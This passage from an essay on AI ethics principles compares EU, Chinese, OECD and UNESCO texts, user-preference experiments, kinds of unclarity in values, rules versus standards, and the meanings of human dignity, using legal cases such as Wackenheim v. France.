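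Fung and Etienne claim that European rules protect personal data from both companies and the state, while Chinese guidelines restrict only companies and malicious actors. This may accurately describe the state's access to data, but it doesn't fit the wording of China's 2021 norms. Article 7 requires those who manage AI to respect privacy and prohibits "improper use of power", and the norms define management to include making laws and policies. Without an enforcement clause, the article may not restrain officials much. On privacy, the EU and China differ more in their institutions than in the wording of the principle.

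Culture is also an incomplete explanation. Fung and Etienne argue that Confucian respect for authority supports Chinese citizens' trust in their government. But they add that Japan, which has a similar heritage, has lower trust in government than many EU countries, particularly since the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Recent political experience seems to matter at least as much as philosophy.

Issuers in the same country also differ. Jobin and colleagues found that companies wrote less about discrimination than about fairness or bias. Such patterns are not very stable across samples. A comment on downes.ca quotes a finding that universities and non-profits mention fairness less than other issuers do, but in the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues coded, civil-society groups named fairness more often than companies did.

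What a set of principles demands can depend as much on who was absent from the drafting as on who was present. UNESCO states in its preamble that low- and middle-income countries "have been underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". Its text, which those countries helped to adopt, gives the most technologically advanced countries "a responsibility of solidarity with the least advanced", so that poorer countries can share in AI's benefits and development. The five principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy, include no duty of one country to another. The OECD does ask governments to co-operate, but this is a weaker demand than asking richer countries to share. This is fairly good evidence that membership affects content, though the two organisations also have different mandates.

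### What users choose

If people in different countries want different things from AI, their governments would have a reason to write different lists. Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, tested whether people's preferences differ by country with 829 participants: 246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia. They assigned each person at random to imagine a medical diagnosis, a bank loan application or a course of study, then had them choose between two AI systems 11 times. Each system was described by four of the 11 principles from the 2019 survey, in short phrases such as "designed to be fair in operation".

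From the choices, the team estimated a weight for each principle. A system's score V is the sum of the weights of its principles, and the probability that someone chooses system A over system B is

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

Privacy had the highest weight (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). Sustainability (0.016) was statistically indistinguishable from solidarity, which the team fixed at zero as the baseline. These preferences are weak. If two systems differ only in that one offers privacy and the other solidarity, the formula gives the first a 56% chance of being chosen.

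The weights differed between countries:

| Principle | China | Germany | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.076 | 0.229 | 0.372 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.141 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Transparency | 0.126 | 0.186 | 0.216 |
| Non-maleficence | 0.039 | 0.196 | 0.361 |

Americans were close to the average but gave more weight to trust. The type of use mattered about as much as the country. Avoiding harm gained 0.150 in the medical setting and lost 0.093 in the loan setting, where fairness became the most important principle. A ranking that suited a country's hospitals might therefore be wrong for its banks.

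Noisier answers could explain part of the gap between the Chinese and American results, because this kind of model gives lower weights for everything to people who choose less consistently. Carroll and colleagues found differences between countries, but their test could not separate weaker preferences from noisier choices. The Chinese participants also came from a different survey platform and were younger, with 67% under 35, compared with 30% of the Americans. The order of fairness and privacy within China is also uncertain, because the gap between them is small relative to the margin of error.

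When the team sorted participants by their pattern of choices, the largest group, 47%, showed no clear preference except a slight one for responsibility. Carroll and colleagues suggest that these people may trust institutions to oversee AI for them. They may also have found the phrases too similar to care which they chose. The experiment measured preferences for words, so a German and a Chinese participant who both chose "privacy" could have had different protections in mind.

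### Independent agreement or copying

Like the African strategies that Faveri and Bhasin studied, lists with similar wording could result from independent agreement or from copying. If drafters reached the same view separately, each new list is further evidence that the principles are widely acceptable. A copy is much weaker evidence, though a government may copy a text because it approves of it.

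The G20 principles are an acknowledged case of copying, but other cases are harder to classify. The OECD's expert group met between September 2018 and February 2019, while the EU's group was also at work. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the EU group published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments on it. Neither group could have read the other's final text, but the OECD's experts could have read the European draft during roughly the last two months of their meetings.

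UNESCO's text shows clearer signs of borrowing. Like the OECD two years earlier, it assigns duties to "AI actors", whom it defines by their part in the "AI system life cycle". Two groups of drafters are unlikely to have invented both terms independently, though experts who advised both groups could have carried the terms from one to the other. Unlike the OECD, UNESCO counted end users among the actors, included financing and dismantling in the life cycle, and declined to adopt a single definition of AI.

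Unusual shared phrases of this kind are better evidence of copying than shared words such as "fairness", which any drafter might choose. Drafts and minutes would be better still, since they would show which texts a committee had available and whether anyone objected to a principle before it was adopted. Revisions can also help. If the OECD changes a heading and other issuers make the same change within a year or two, they are probably following the OECD. Evidence for independent agreement would have to come from groups that deliberated without an existing list to work from, gave their own reasons and still arrived at similar demands. Such groups would now be hard to find among governments.

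*Ethics Without Teeth?* uses a third account, from Winston, a scholar of international norms. Winston argues that a modern norm is usually a "norm cluster", a bounded collection of related problems, values and behaviours. Governments that adopt the norm can combine these parts differently, and others accept the result as "close enough". For AI, the problem is how to govern the technology, the values include fairness and privacy, and the behaviours are the mechanisms for putting those values into effect. On this account, norms can be expected to vary in part as they spread, so no special explanation is needed when the same values come with different demands.

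The account fits UNESCO's reuse of the OECD's terms well, but it also fits almost any other mixture of similarity and difference. Testing it would require saying in advance which combinations are not close enough, for example whether a list that included privacy but exempted the state would still belong. The account also describes what governments accept from each other, which is of limited use to a company that has to satisfy two governments.

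### The objection from Western authorship

According to the comment on downes.ca, the apparent consensus on AI ethics is probably "an illusion created by a marked imbalance in the origins" of the people who write the principles. The sample of Jobin and colleagues supports the claim of imbalance, since issuers in the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Canada, Norway and Iceland supplied 56 of the 84 documents. If most lists come from countries with similar laws and universities, their agreement is weak evidence that the rest of the world agrees.

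One reply is that the rest of the world has since signed, as all 193 member states adopted the UNESCO text, according to UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation*. The text includes transparency, privacy and accountability, and it also makes a specific demand that AI should not be used for "social scoring or mass surveillance". But adopting a text is easier than writing one, especially when it is voluntary, and states could sign the surveillance clause while disagreeing about which of their programmes count as mass surveillance.

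Another reply is that texts from outside the West use the same words. China's committee put privacy, fairness and accountability in its norms, and *Ethics Without Teeth?* finds privacy and transparency in more than three-quarters of the African declarations it covers. This shows that the words are acceptable well beyond Europe and North America. It is weaker evidence that drafters there would have chosen them unprompted, since they had the earlier lists to work from.

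A third reply is that the origin of a principle does not determine whether it is right. A patient in Lagos has as much reason as one in Paris to want to know why software refused her treatment. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects transparency merely because Americans and Europeans wrote about it first, but it doesn't help with values that the early drafters left out. "Harmony and friendship" comes first among the eight Chinese principles that Fung and Etienne discuss, but harmony is not one of the 11 categories from the 2019 survey. Carroll and colleagues took their options from that survey, so their Chinese participants could not choose it. Solidarity, perhaps the nearest option, had almost no weight in China, but nobody knows how much weight harmony would have had.

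## Vague, ambiguous, general or contested: four ways a value can be unclear

Issuers can attach such different demands to one word partly because the word is unclear. Critics usually call these words "vague", but that label covers four problems, each with its own remedy. A term is *vague* if it has one sense but no sharp boundary, *ambiguous* if it has two or more senses, and *general* if its meaning is clear but it omits details needed to act. It is *essentially contested* if people who understand each other still dispute its proper use because they disagree about what matters.

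Suppose a city's housing office buys an AI system that chats with applicants for public housing and then ranks them for vacant flats. The city tells the supplier to follow four principles: let people know early on that they are talking to a machine, be transparent, allow applicants to appeal, and allocate homes justly.

### Problems that better drafting can fix

"Early" is vague. A notice in the chatbot's first message is early and one after an hour is not, but nobody can name the exact message at which a notice stops being early. Setting a cutoff, such as "before the applicant types anything", fixes this. The cutoff is partly arbitrary, since a notice a few seconds later would help almost as much, but the supplier can follow it and an inspector can check it.

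"Transparent" is ambiguous. In ethics guidelines, a transparent system is one whose workings people can see or have explained to them. In computing, a transparent process is often one that users don't notice, such as encryption that runs in the background. An engineer who knew only the computing sense could comply by hiding the AI completely. The city has to choose a sense and state it, because drawing a line between more and less transparency wouldn't help. Context usually settles an ambiguity this crude, but it helps less when both senses fit, as with the "users" of hiring software in China's 2021 norms, who could be employers or applicants.

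The right to appeal is general. In *What Vagueness and Inconsistency Tell Us About Interpretation*, the philosopher Scott Soames (2010) recalls a benefits officer asking whether he had children young enough for his insurance policy. Soames answered that both were over 21, and the officer called this too vague, because some children remain eligible until they turn 26. "Over 21" has one sense and an exact boundary, but it didn't give the officer enough information. Similarly, everyone knows what an appeal is, but the housing office can't set one up without knowing who will hear it, how long applicants have, and whether the flat stays empty in the meantime. The remedy is to add as much detail as the reader's task requires, which may be none for a councillor deciding whether to have appeals at all.

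One word can be unclear in several of these ways at once. In *Seeing sense*, Durant finds multiple senses, vagueness and contestability in the basic vocabulary of law, including "justice", "authority" and "rights", so AI guidelines are not unusual in this.

### Why a definition does not settle what is just

Two applicants want the same flat. One has worked and paid taxes in the city for 20 years. The other is a newly arrived care worker whose family of four shares a damp room. The councillors know all this and still disagree about who should have the flat.

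The philosopher W. B. Gallie introduced the term "essentially contested concept" for disputes of this kind. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), he found two rival descriptions of social justice in popular use: that individuals get what they have earned, or that what people produce together is distributed so that everyone who co-operates can lead a worthwhile life. The long-standing resident has the better claim under the first description, and the care worker probably has it under the second.

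Gallie's main illustration is an imaginary sport, something like skittles, in which each team has its own style of bowling. One relies on speed, and others on direction, height, swerve or spin. The "champions" are whichever team plays best, but there are no points or official judges. Each team's supporters call their team the champions and try to win over other teams' supporters. Even when one team has by far the most supporters, the others still don't concede that it plays best.

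Gallie sets seven conditions for such a concept, including these five. Using the concept expresses approval of some achievement. The achievement has several parts, and people can reasonably rank those parts in different orders. New circumstances can change what counts as achieving it in ways nobody can predict. Each side also knows that others use the concept differently, and defends its own use against theirs.

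A dispute could meet these five conditions even if the two sides were confused and talking about different things, so Gallie adds two more. All sides must trace their use of the term back to an original example whose authority they accept, and it must be plausible that their rivalry helps to preserve or develop what was good in that example. In the sport, the example is an earlier team that everyone admires, some for its speed and others for its aim.

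The last two conditions are useful against people who call every unclear value contested. Karklina (2022) warns that people are tempted to call human dignity contested because the label relieves them of the pressure to define it. Gallie concedes that even art, democracy and social justice don't fit all seven conditions perfectly, so applying the label to an AI principle takes judgement. If two engineers disagree about "transparent" only because one has the computing sense in mind, a footnote stating which sense is meant will end their dispute.

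Gallie also notes that an essentially contested concept is ambiguous at first and vague throughout. People stop arguing over a merely ambiguous word once they notice that it stands for two concepts, but clarifying a contested concept doesn't end the dispute. Political philosophers such as John Rawls distinguish a *concept*, which the parties share, from their rival *conceptions* of it. The councillors share the concept of justice as giving people their due, but have different conceptions of what is due. If the city wrote the merit conception into its contract, the supplier would know what to build, but the councillors who favoured the care worker would object that the city had got justice wrong.

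No definition will end that dispute, so the city needs a decision procedure that settles who chooses between the conceptions, whom they must hear first, how long the choice lasts and how someone can challenge it. The council could vote on how many points to give for need and for years of residence, publish the result and vote again after two years. The vote wouldn't show which conception is right, and the losers could go on arguing. Gallie hoped that people would argue better once they recognised a concept as contested, because they would see that rival uses will continue to provide criticism of their own. He also considered that people who lose hope of persuading their opponents might try to eliminate them. Regular votes reduce that danger because the losers get another chance to win.

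### Putting a principle to several judges

One way to test how unclear a principle is in practice is to ask several competent judges whether a specific system complies with it, and see whether they agree. The idea has a basis in the work of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1961), whose chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* in *The Concept of Law* describes plain cases as familiar ones in which there is "general agreement in judgments" about whether a term applies.

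For the housing system, the judges might be a software engineer, a housing lawyer, a tenants' adviser, a social worker and an auditor. All five should have the same file on how the system works, or they may disagree about the facts instead of the principle. Each separately answers "complies", "doesn't comply" or "can't tell", and gives reasons.

The simplest measure is the share of pairs who agree. Five judges form ten pairs, and if four say that the system complies and one says that it doesn't, six of the ten pairs agree. This 60% is less impressive than it sounds, because judges who tossed coins would agree in 50% of pairs on average. It is therefore better to use several systems, including some that seem likely to fail. If judges pass 90% of systems whatever the facts, they will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Statisticians correct for this with a coefficient called kappa:

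κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these judges actually agreed 91% of the time, kappa would be 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. They would have achieved only half the agreement possible beyond chance.

The reasons indicate which remedy to try. If the judges accept a notice in the second message but disagree about one in the fifth, the city should set a cutoff. If the engineer praises the AI for being unobtrusive and the lawyer fails it for the same thing, the city should choose one sense of the word. Several "can't tell" answers suggest that the principle needs more detail. The city can then revise the wording and repeat the test. If the judges now agree on the facts and can state each other's views correctly but still disagree about whether the ranking is just, the concept is probably contested.

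Agreement doesn't prove that the judges are right. Five engineers from one company might agree perfectly because they all read "transparent" in the computing sense. Agreement about an easy system is also weak evidence that the judges would agree about a hard one, so the set should include some borderline systems.

### Munn's case that principles are useless

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argues that unclear values are one of several reasons to give up on lists of principles altogether. The argument runs as follows:

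1. The principles are meaningless, because their terms are so abstract and contested that companies can define them to suit plans they have already made.
2. They are isolated, because the technology industry and the universities that train its engineers largely ignore ethics.
3. They are toothless, because nobody faces a penalty for breaking them.
4. Principles therefore do little to reduce the harm that AI causes.
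5. Money and expertise are limited, so whatever goes into principles leaves less for more effective measures.
6. Principles are therefore a dangerous distraction as well as useless.

One of Munn's examples of a meaningless principle is the Montréal declaration's goal of promoting the well-being of all sentient creatures. Munn objects that information technology helps people to communicate and trade while its carbon emissions harm other creatures. But if "well-being" were meaningless, nobody could tell that the emissions reduce it. The example shows a conflict between the interests of humans and other animals, which the drafters left unresolved. "Sustainability" is a better example. Munn points out that it can mean preserving the conditions for life on the planet, but that the oil and gas industry also uses the word to promote its own AI. This is closer to ambiguity, which an issuer can fix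 by choosing one meaning. Because Munn treats ambiguous, fuzzy and contested terms as a single problem, principles that need a better definition look as hopeless as those that need a decision procedure.

Defenders of guidelines reply that a guideline can require developers to choose a definition of a contested value, test their system against it and publish the choice. Customers and critics would then know what "fair" meant in a particular product. This is a reasonable answer where customers can go elsewhere, but an applicant for public housing usually can't. Guidelines also contain instructions, such as those Ryan and Stahl collected, as well as abstract nouns. In *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, Petersen (2021) takes conflicts between values seriously, such as those between accuracy, privacy and transparency in software that helps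 courts sentence offenders, but treats them as a problem for decision-makers to work through, alongside the general advantages of guidelines.

Munn expects translating values into technical requirements to be "difficult or even impossible", and criticises Hagendorff for suggesting that engineers have fixes for privacy and fairness. But an auditor can check whether the housing office encrypts its records even if philosophers don't agree on a full definition of privacy. Applicants are better off if the office does so, though encryption serves only one understanding of privacy.

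The evidence for isolation includes interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at five companies developing AI. Everyone interviewed agreed that ethics was important but said that their own development practices took no account of it. Five companies are too few to describe an industry, though the unanimous answer is striking. Munn also cites a review of 12 Australian university curricula, which covered professional conduct but neglected the effects of computing on society. Defenders reply that some guidelines address company culture, for instance by requiring internal audits and open communication with the people a system affects. This answers the charge that guidelines ignore culture, but managers have to carry out the requirements, and in Munn's account they are part of the problem.

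Munn has a better case for calling principles toothless. In 2019 Google announced an outside council of philosophers, engineers and policy experts to check its projects against its AI principles, but the council had no power to stop any of them. O'Hara (2026) makes the same point more generally in *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics*: "There is no legal demand to be ethical". The usual reply is that others can make the principles enforceable. The city could write its principles into the supplier's contract and withhold payment for a breach. The EU's CE mark is another model, since the makers of many products certify for themselves that they meet European requirements and are legally liable if they don't. Those who reply this way largely accept that lists lack penalties when they are published, but they show that this is no reason to throw the text away.

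The claim about distraction is the weakest part of the argument. Munn gives no figures for what organisations spend on principles, and no evidence that they would otherwise have spent the money on something better. Principles can also help lawmakers, as the EU's guidelines did before the AI Act.

Munn's alternatives are also less separate from principles than the argument requires. The narrow ones are standard documents that record where a dataset came from, reports on how well a model works for different groups, and audits backed by fines. These are ways of carrying out transparency and accountability, which are already on most lists. Chatham House, the London policy institute, warns that without major advances in how auditors work, audits may themselves be "toothless". Munn's broader alternative is "AI justice", which includes consulting children, migrants and others who bear the worst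 effects of AI but seldom have a say. Consultation is sensible, but justice is one of Gallie's examples of a contested concept, so Munn can't rely on it if being contested makes a term useless.

What remains of the argument is still important. A list with no one to interpret or enforce it will probably change little.

### Open texture, rules and standards

A text can leave hard cases undecided and still be useful, as much of the law does. Hart's example is a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this feature of general language *open texture*. However carefully someone drafts a rule, there can be cases with reasons both for and against applying its words.

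Hart gives two causes. Legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and they don't fully know what they want until an unforeseen case makes them choose. Before the toy car case comes up, nobody has decided how much quiet to give up for a child's pleasure. Legislators could define "vehicle" exactly in advance, but they would be settling the question "in the dark". People writing AI principles in 2019 were in much the same position. Few can have decided what a chatbot that imitates a dead relative should disclose to a grieving family.

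Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that Hart had not gone far enough. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses Fuller's example of a group that wants to put a military truck in the park as a memorial. The truck works perfectly and anyone would ordinarily call it a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell what a rule covers, even in seemingly plain cases, without considering its purpose. The housing chatbot's notice could raise the same difficulty. "Before the applicant types anything" is exact, but if a caseworker types for a blind applicant, a notice on the screen meets that requirement even though the applicant can't read it. People applying an exact principle therefore still need to know its purpose.

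Legislators still have to decide how much to settle in advance. Lawyers distinguish a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, from a *standard*, such as a duty to drive reasonably. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Legislators decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more effort to write, because someone has to work out the right answer first, but they are easier to apply. Under a standard, each driver has to guess what is reasonable and each court has to decide whether the guess was good enough.

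The choice therefore depends heavily on how often the question comes up. Let F be the cost of writing the rule or the standard, c the cost of applying it once, and n the number of times people apply it. The rule is cheaper overall if

F(rule) + n × c(rule) < F(standard) + n × c(standard)

Suppose that a rule on chatbot notices costs $500,000 in research and consultation, and a standard costs $100,000. Each application costs $500 under the rule and $2,500 under the standard. The rule costs $400,000 more to write but saves $2,000 per application, so it is cheaper overall after 200 applications. Companies run far more than 200 chatbots, so a rule suits the notices well. A city that expects to buy one unusual ranking system in a decade may do better with a standard.

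A rule can also give the wrong answer. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour, for example, is too high in thick fog and needlessly low on an empty motorway at noon. On Hart's account, a rule works well when one feature of an act nearly always outweighs everything else, as with killing, where the exceptions are few and easy to describe. Telling people that they are talking to a machine is a fairly good candidate for a rule, but what counts as "safe" depends on too many circumstances.

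*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) distinguishes how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. A speed limit is a simple rule, and a tax code is a very detailed one. A standard can begin as three words and become detailed as courts apply it. So it is not a fault in itself for AI principles to be short, provided somebody supplies the detail later.

### Courts, precedent and someone to decide

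A legal system has people whose job is to settle what unclear words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* says that law must provide for the "authoritative resolution of disputes" over the words that lawmakers use. In the 1951 English case *Garner v Burr*, a man had fitted iron wheels to his chicken coop and pulled it along a road behind a tractor. Using a vehicle on the road without air-filled tyres was an offence. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they didn't consider a chicken coop a vehicle. The appeal court reversed their decision, partly because Parliament had wanted to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels damage. The judges may have stretched the word, but other farmers now knew that the law covered a chicken coop pulled along the road on iron wheels.

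The farmers could rely on the decision because of precedent, the practice by which courts follow earlier rulings in similar cases. Hart compares precedent to the work of a regulator. A legislature may require "safe systems of work" and leave an administrative body to specify, after hearing arguments, what is safe in each industry. In negligence law, courts work out what counts as reasonable care case by case, so people may learn only afterwards, from a court, that they failed to meet the standard. Regulators can avoid this problem by not imposing penalties until they have published the details.

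Most AI lists have no body that rules on complaints about particular systems. A family who thought the housing system had ranked them unjustly could cite a dozen declarations, but none of the issuers would hear their complaint. The next family would have the same declarations and no earlier ruling to rely on. A principle in these lists is as easy to draft as what Kaplow calls a standard, but nobody does the later work of deciding what it requires in particular cases.

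The city could do that work itself by giving an ombudsman the power to decide applicants' complaints, publish reasons and follow earlier decisions. The ombudsman might decide early on that ten years on the waiting list don't outweigh a child's asthma in a damp room. The housing office would then know who should get the flat, even if Gallie's two sides still disagreed about justice.

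## Human dignity: one word with several meanings

Jobin and colleagues found dignity in only 13 of their 84 documents, but texts that include it often put it first. It is the first of the three values in South Korea's 2026 principles, the first of the three values behind Japan's principles, and part of the first principle in the Council of Europe's convention. Anyone applying these texts needs to know which sense of "dignity" each one uses, because different senses can lead to opposite decisions in the same case.

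### Four senses

"Dignity" used to mean rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dignity*, the word wasn't consistently used to mean a worth that everybody shares until about 1830 to 1850. It can also mean composure, or living up to one's own standards, as when someone keeps their dignity while a stranger insults them. AI principles are mostly about how to treat people, and four senses of the word matter for that.

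*Equal inner worth* is the sense that philosophers associate with Immanuel Kant. In 1785 he argued that human beings have a worth beyond any price, and that everyone must therefore always treat people "as an end" and "never merely as a means". A hospital uses its nurses as a means of treating patients, but not merely as a means if they took the job freely and the hospital respects their own aims. A hospital that secretly tests a drug on its patients uses them merely as a means. Scholars dispute whether Kant really based respect for people on an inner worth, but people have long used the formula regardless of that dispute.

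*High rank* is the old meaning of dignity, extended to everyone. Waldron (2009), a legal philosopher, takes human dignity to be "the high and equal rank of every human" person. He compares a person's normal status today to an earl's rather than a peasant's (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Dignity, Rank, and Rights*). In *Law, Dignity and Self-Control*, he describes this status as legal, political and social, so it depends partly on how institutions behave. An office that ignores a man's letters treats him as someone of low rank, even though it isn't using him as a means to anything.

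The last two senses come from Beyleveld and Brownsword (2001), in *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw*. *Dignity as empowerment* identifies dignity with a person's autonomy and bases human rights on it, so respecting someone's dignity largely means respecting their choices. *Dignity as constraint* covers several views that people have duties to dignity, which can limit their choices even for themselves. Germany's Constitutional Court has taken the second kind of view, holding that dignity belongs to humanity as a species, so individuals cannot give it up. Beyleveld and Brownsword mainly favour empowerment, but they base it on people's vulnerability as well as their ability to choose.

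### Wackenheim v. France

The UN Human Rights Committee's *Manuel Wackenheim v. France* (2002) describes a French case in which empowerment and constraint conflicted. In 1991, Manuel Wackenheim, who has dwarfism, began earning his living from "dwarf tossing". He wore protective gear, and customers at discotheques threw him short distances onto an air bed. The mayors of Morsang-sur-Orge and Aix-en-Provence each banned one such event.

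Wackenheim challenged both bans and at first won. The court in Versailles held that even if the show was degrading, a mayor could not ban it unless local circumstances required it. The court in Marseille held that the show did not affront human dignity. In October 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, overturned both rulings. It decided that respect for human dignity is part of public order, which mayors have the power to protect, and that they could ban the show whatever the local circumstances. The company stopped holding the events, and Wackenheim lost his job.

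Both sides then appealed to dignity. Wackenheim told the Committee that there was no work for people with dwarfism in France and that "dignity consists in having a job". His lawyer asked whether courts would now rule on citizens' happiness. The French government replied that the ban ensured respect for Wackenheim's own dignity, and that it would be shocking to abandon such a basic principle for one man's material interests.

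The Committee ruled most of the complaints inadmissible and considered only whether the ban discriminated against people with dwarfism. It didn't decide which side was right about dignity. It found no violation, because only people with dwarfism could be thrown and because France had shown that the ban was necessary to protect public order, including human dignity. It accepted that similar grounds might justify banning other activities that remained legal.

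Kant's formula and Waldron's rank don't settle the case either. The customers used Wackenheim for their amusement, but he had agreed to it and wanted to continue, so it is debatable whether they used him merely as a means. Being thrown seems incompatible with the high rank Waldron gives everyone, but so does being told which jobs are beneath you. The government would have had a stronger case with evidence that the shows led people to mistreat others with dwarfism, who had not agreed to anything. The Committee's account mentions the interests of the wider community but records no such evidence.

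### Macklin's argument that dignity is useless

If a court can use the word against the man whose dignity it is protecting, it is tempting to give the word up. Ruth Macklin proposed this for medical ethics in a 2003 essay in the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics* summarises the main steps. With one unstated premise added at the start, the argument is:

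1. Medical ethics needs a concept only if it adds something that clearer principles leave out.
2. When people appeal to dignity at the end of life, they mean that doctors should respect a patient's autonomy in decisions about treatment.
3. In other debates they mean some other familiar principle, such as respect for persons, confidentiality, or a ban on discrimination and abuse.
4. When they mean none of these, "dignity" is a slogan that takes the place of an argument.
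5. Medical ethics can therefore drop the word "without any loss of content".

There is good evidence for the fourth premise. The President's Council, which advised the United States government, put "human dignity" in the title of a report on cloning, but Macklin complained that it never analysed the concept. Meilaender concedes that the Council may not always have clarified the term as it should have.

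The second premise doesn't always hold. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* finds two notions of dignity in the English and French debates. One is respect for autonomy, as Macklin says, but the other is respect for a humanity that no patient can lose. In *Pretty v. United Kingdom*, a case about assisted suicide, the European Court of Human Rights arguably gave the second notion more weight than the patient's own view of her dignity. Even if that decision was wrong, the court wasn't using "dignity" to mean autonomy.

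Critics of the third premise look for wrongs that the other principles miss. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* gives the example of voluntary slavery. If respecting people's worth meant only respecting their autonomy, owning someone who had agreed to it would not be undignified. Another example is the treatment of the dead. In 1625 the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius argued that human dignity requires armies to bury even their enemies instead of leaving them to wild animals. A dead soldier can no longer make choices that others could respect, and his relatives may never learn what happened to the body.

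"Respect for persons" may cover both the slave and the soldier, as Macklin could argue, but a principle broad enough to protect corpses and to overrule a willing slave is no longer much clearer than dignity. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), which reviews the replies to Macklin, points out that people also use "autonomy" and "respect for persons" vaguely and as slogans. This is a fair reply to the demand to drop only dignity, but it doesn't help a nurse or an engineer who has to act on any of these words.

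### How courts use the word

Courts have had to apply the idea of human dignity, with mixed results. McCrudden's *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (2008) compares their decisions across many countries and finds a minimum core of three claims: every human being has intrinsic worth; other people should respect that worth and not treat anyone in ways inconsistent with it; and the state exists for the individual, not the other way round. This core is specific enough to rule out slavery based on race and any doctrine that treats citizens as the property of a nation.

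Beyond the core, judges disagree widely about what dignity requires. In Germany, dignity is one reason the state must provide at least a minimal subsistence, while in Hungary it is not a basis for social rights. Canada's Supreme Court upheld a scheme that paid people under 30 benefits below the poverty line unless they joined work programmes, partly because it considered that the scheme promoted their self-sufficiency and so their dignity. A German court held that women who performed in peep shows lost their dignity even though they had chosen the work. A later decision did not follow this approach.

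McCrudden argues that the word "dignity" is popular because judges can use it to compare conflicting rights on what looks like a common scale, adapt an international right to local conditions, and derive rights that a text leaves out. Israel's parliament could not agree to include equality in its 1992 law on human dignity and liberty, but the Supreme Court later derived a right to equality from dignity. These uses are a reason to doubt Macklin's first premise, because a word can be useful to an institution without adding a precise idea. But they also make it harder for people to know in advance what a court will decide.

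In 2008, Canada's Supreme Court retreated from using dignity as a legal test for discrimination. It called dignity "an abstract and subjective notion" that was confusing to apply and had become an extra burden on people bringing claims. For instance, a woman who could show that a law treated her worse because of her sex might also have had to show that it injured her dignity.

The word "dignity" was more useful in a British case from 2005. The government had withdrawn support from asylum seekers who did not apply promptly on arrival, and they weren't allowed to work either. Britain's highest court ruled that this was inhuman or degrading treatment, using damage to human dignity as a standard for what counts as degrading. The judges had a specific form of treatment to assess, a legal ban to apply and a threshold of severity, all of which AI principles usually lack.

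### What three AI texts mean by it

UNESCO's Recommendation comes closest to using dignity in the sense of equal inner worth. It relates dignity to the intrinsic and equal worth of every individual, regardless of sex, age, disability or other characteristics, and says that AI should not harm or subordinate anyone. It also says that people who rely on AI for care, including older people, should never be treated as objects.

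The South Korean government's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026) combines several senses of dignity in one short clause. It describes a hoped-for society in which everyone is respected as an end and not a means, and fully enjoys "dignity and human rights". It then calls people masters of their own lives, who judge and choose for themselves even when they use AI. Finally, it links dignity to taking part in decisions that affect one's life, and says anyone may join in collective decisions about how to build and use AI.

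The clause defines dignity partly by using the word "dignity", and it leaves out Kant's "merely". Read literally, it would rule out all employment, since employers use their staff as a means. The drafters surely meant the usual formula. They also say that they do not rank their values and principles in advance, so the text doesn't settle cases where respecting a person's choice would let others use that person. Under the principle of fairness and inclusiveness, the annex defines participation only as a chance to give an opinion and have it considered in discussions of AI, without a right to help develop each system.

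The Victorian Law Reform Commission lists "Human dignity and individual autonomy" as the heading of one principle in the Council of Europe's convention. Naming both is only weak evidence that the drafters meant different things by them, since lawyers often pair words that mean nearly the same. Still, the heading allows for the two to conflict, as they did for Wackenheim.

### Three AI cases

Three hypothetical cases show how much depends on the sense:

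- A care home gives a woman with advanced dementia a talking robot cat. She enjoys its company and believes it is alive. The home then cuts staff visits to her room from four a day to two.
- A man uses an image generator to turn a photograph of a colleague into a sexual picture and sends it to his friends. She did not consent.
- Software rejects a man's claim for a disability benefit. The email comes from an address that doesn't accept replies, and the office has no telephone line for applicants.

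| Sense of dignity | Robot cat | Sexual picture | Automated refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal inner worth | Wrong if the home uses her to save money | Wrong | Unclear |
| High rank | Wrong if she gets less human attention than people who can complain | Wrong | Wrong |
| Respect for choice | Depends on her past and present wishes | Wrong | Acceptable if he can understand and challenge it |
| Limit on choice | Possibly wrong even if she once asked for it | Wrong, and possibly wrong even with consent | Possibly wrong even if applicants prefer it |

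The robot cat is a hard case partly because some senses of dignity may not cover the woman. *Dignity in the care of older people* notes that Kant's version seems to depend on rationality, which she is losing. *Dignity as recognition respect* reports that the philosopher Suzy Killmister reserves dignity for people who can reason about their own principles, while holding that others still deserve moral consideration. The paper itself argues for extending dignity to people who can't reason this way. That seems the better choice for an AI principle, since people who can't object to their treatment are among those who most need protection, and McCrudden's minimum core already includes every human being.

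Respect for choice also protects her, but less. She may have written instructions before her illness, and she can still push the cat away. *Reclaiming human dignity* warns that if dignity means only autonomy, people may think a patient with impaired autonomy has lost her dignity. A care home that reasoned this way might stop asking what she wants.

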